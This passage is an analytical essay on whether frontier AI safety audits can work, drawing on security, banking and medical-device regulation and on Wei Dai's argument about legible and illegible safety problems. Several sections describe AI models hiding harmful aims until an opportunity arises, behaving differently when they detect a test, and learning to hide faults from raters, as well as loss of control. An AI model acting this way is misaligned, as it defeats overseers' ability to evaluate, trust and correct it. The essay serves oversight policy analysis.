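Ee and colleagues recommend using the functional, lifecycle and threat-based approaches together, because no single layer of defence is reliable enough alone. They applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. The commitments lacked, among other things, a pre-release review that depended on the results of risk assessments, and a plan for monitoring models and responding to incidents after release. The threat-based approach would be little help with a model that acquired a harmful aim by accident during training.

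### The argument from precedent

The security record suggests the following argument about frontier AI companies:

1. Outsiders cannot observe how safe a company's models are.
2. Companies are rewarded for safety work that outsiders can see.
3. Examiners depend on the companies they examine.
4. Visible safety work will therefore drift away from actual safety.

The conclusion also assumes that looking safe is cheaper than being safe. This is true of staff training records but much less true of outside scans for unpatched servers, so whether the argument holds depends on the kind of safety work.

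Anybody with an account can check whether a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but outsiders cannot see how staff use unreleased models, and even the developer may not know a model's aims. A law could force a used-car dealer to say which cars are lemons, because the dealer knows, but a disclosure law will not reveal a flaw that an AI company has not found. Examiners would need better methods to find such flaws, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

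Companies do gain from visible safety work, although the pressure seems to come more from governments than from customers, who ask mainly about their own data. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, regardless of what the auditor is later allowed to see.

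An example from banking suggests how companies use discretion. International regulators let the largest banks choose, within a range, how to fund the buffer that protects others if a bank fails. A speaker at the CSET workshops said that banks typically choose the riskiest option allowed because it is the most profitable. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that when a standard allows a range, its writers should expect most businesses to pick one end. AI companies have even more freedom under their safety frameworks, because they set the limits themselves.

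Private auditors plainly depend on the companies they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, responded to the White House agreement by asking who would audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that only accredited firms may do this work would presumably benefit Schellman. But the question is fair, and people with less to gain have raised it too. Narayanan and colleagues warned in 2023 that without bodies to accredit certifiers, organisations might seek out the most lenient ones.

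Government institutes depend on companies for access to their models. According to the commentary *The Vetting*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements for testing before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI doesn't need their fees, but the agreements are voluntary, and an institute may hesitate to judge companies harshly if they can end its access.

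The comparison holds best for claims about a model's aims, which are hard to check and easy to support with a long report. It is weakest for safeguards that any outsider can test by attacking them.

### Differences that make AI safety harder to judge

Most serious security breaches eventually come to light because thieves use the stolen cards, sell the data or demand a ransom. Spies, however, try to leave no trace and may succeed for years. A harmful aim in an AI model could stay hidden more easily, because the model may behave well until it has an unusual opportunity, and any damage it does before then may look like ordinary mistakes. Years without a known incident are therefore weaker evidence that a model's aims are safe than that a payment network is secure.

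Security also has controls with known effects, such as installing software patches promptly, but alignment, the work of giving models the aims their developers intend, has few. Ee and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that one NIST catalogue lists 1,000 security controls in 20 families and that AI had no equivalent. Somebody could write a catalogue for AI quickly, but without evidence of what each entry achieves, an auditor could confirm only that a company had followed it.

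The same gap makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a hidden flaw, and that a test finds 90% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. Then 82 models pass, of which 2 are flawed, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being flawed. If the test finds only 10% of the flaws, 98 models pass, of which 18 are flawed, so the chance is 18.4%, only slightly lower than the 20% before the test. To measure how many flaws a test finds, researchers need models they know are flawed. They can build some on purpose, but those may differ from models that acquire a flaw naturally.

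Changes to AI models add to the uncertainty. The CSET workshops discussed a problem with American medical devices called predicate creep. A manufacturer can get faster approval for a device that is substantially equivalent to an approved one, and the new device can then serve as the basis for the next. Each change may look harmless while the product gradually becomes quite different from the one that somebody tested. If each of 20 updates had a 3% chance of introducing a new danger, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

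1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Narayanan and colleagues expect this to be worse for AI. Developers revise models continually, nobody can reliably predict what a change in training data or size will do, and even an unaltered model may behave differently in new surroundings. They recommend that government agencies review important systems at least once a year and after any significant change.

An AI model that can detect a test may behave differently during it, whereas a firewall works the same whether or not an auditor is watching. Staff at audited companies also prepare for inspections, and examiners have dealt with that for decades by arriving unannounced or checking old records. Neither method works if the model can detect from the task itself that the task is artificial. This weakens the evidence from behavioural tests, but not the evidence from inspecting an AI company's computers, logs or decisions.

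Finally, some AI failures might be irreversible. Security practitioners have learned a lot from disasters, often slowly. Mitch and colleagues describe a 1965 blackout that affected more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States. The electricity industry then adopted voluntary reliability measures, but further blackouts followed, including the largest in 2003, before a 2005 law led to compulsory standards. Forty years of trial and error was tolerable because power was restored each time. A society that lost control of a powerful AI system, or suffered an attack with an engineered disease, might not get a second chance.

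Governments sometimes act before a disaster. The US government introduced security standards for high-risk chemical facilities as a precaution against theft or sabotage. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of one of these sites. But the legal authority for the programme expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce the standards. A rule may be especially easy to let lapse when success means that nothing happens. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which of the security regimes they studied worked best, so anyone who copies one for AI is using a design with unproven results.

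### Differences that make it easier

There are very few frontier AI companies. The White House agreement covers six, whereas card networks oversee huge numbers of merchants and rely mostly on questionnaires and automated scans. Sixty examiners could keep a team of ten in each of the six companies all year. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced that American and British institutes would test the company's frontier models and assess its safeguards, so close examination is possible when a developer agrees to it. But having so few companies also makes a private auditor more dependent on its clients, because losing one of six possible clients would hurt it more than losing one of hundreds.

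Many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake. Some joined because they feared what badly designed AI could do, and they may insist on work that no customer would notice. This weakens the assumption that companies do only what is rewarded. But security engineers often care about their work too, and managers can still overrule or underfund them. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of neglected AI risks, argues that a concerned leader who slows down will face pressure from investors, lose their job or fall behind competitors. They add that many leaders and early employees at today's laboratories started out very worried about safety and are now racing.

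That argument is not based on measurement, and there is some evidence against it. Anthropic has published findings that made its models look worse, including an outside evaluator's advice not to release one. Concern among staff probably helps most when they have the authority to delay a release, or can talk to an outside examiner without risking their jobs. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that professional organisations run whistleblower protection programmes and collect anonymous reports on AI risks, so that an employee's warning does not depend on one manager's reaction.

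Some visible safety measures provide real protection. A company can show regulators a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, and the same filter obstructs attackers. Outsiders can try to break it, and the company can fix the flaws they find. The commentary *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* reports that CAISI said its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Misuse is the part of AI safety most like ordinary security, because it involves human attackers, a barrier and new attacks that defenders can learn from. Bug bounties and hostile review should therefore work well here too, although a skilled group that gets past the filter is unlikely to announce it.

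### Wei Dai's argument about visible problems

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that protection that works could still make people less safe overall. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes they are unlikely to release an AI system while such a problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release the system anyway. Solving legible problems then brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for someone mainly worried about human extinction.

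Suppose the legible problems will take five years to solve and the illegible ones eight, and that leaders will release a powerful system as soon as the legible ones are solved. The effect of some extra researchers depends on what they work on:

| What the extra researchers do | Release | Work left on illegible problems at release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 5 years | 3 years |
| Solve the legible problems two years sooner | After 3 years | 5 years |
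| Solve the illegible problems two years sooner | After 5 years | 1 year |
| Persuade leaders that the illegible problems are real | After 8 years | None |

This is why Dai thinks making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it. This worry differs from security theater because the work on legible problems is real, and the company can truthfully say it solved them.

Dai's examples of legible problems include models that express a wish for human extinction or help terrorists build biological weapons. Dai at first declined to give examples of illegible problems, saying most readers would dismiss them. The later list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the concentration of power after AI surpasses people, and the danger of relying on AI for safety research if it is bad at philosophy. It also includes "the problem of illegible problems", because leaders may not realise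 that they shouldn't base decisions only on the problems they can see.

The most common objection in the replies is that leaders do not wait for legible problems to be solved. One commenter recalls that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expects competition would push companies to release a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answers that the argument then applies to whichever problems do delay a release. This keeps the argument logically sound, but it may then cover very few problems.

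Other commenters defend work on legible problems directly:

- One distrusts any argument for not fixing something because other people will respond badly to the fix. Dai replies that the same reasoning would excuse work on making AI more powerful. The commenter sees a difference, because that work builds the dangerous thing itself.
- Another says that much useful work doesn't affect release dates. A better written specification of how a model should behave, for example, would make the model safer without bringing it out any sooner.
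- The same commenter thinks the best time to work on a problem is often when it has become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it.
- Dai acknowledges a related argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may need to solve legible problems first to gain the knowledge for harder ones.
- Research on legible problems can also produce bad news. If attacks on safeguards keep succeeding, the results support more cautious policies.

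One commenter goes further than Dai and argues that progress on legible problems often makes hidden ones worse. The commenter's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This can remove rude or dangerous replies, but the model may also learn to hide faults from its raters.

The security record supports the main objection to Dai's argument. FedRAMP authorised Microsoft's GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts, so a problem that officials could see did not stop the approval. Dai's argument is stronger where a company has promised not to release a model until it has particular safeguards, as some safety frameworks do for biological weapons. Building those safeguards removes an obstacle to release. But leaving them unbuilt for that reason would be a mistake, since a competitor might release a similar model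 without them, and the people they protect would be in danger immediately.
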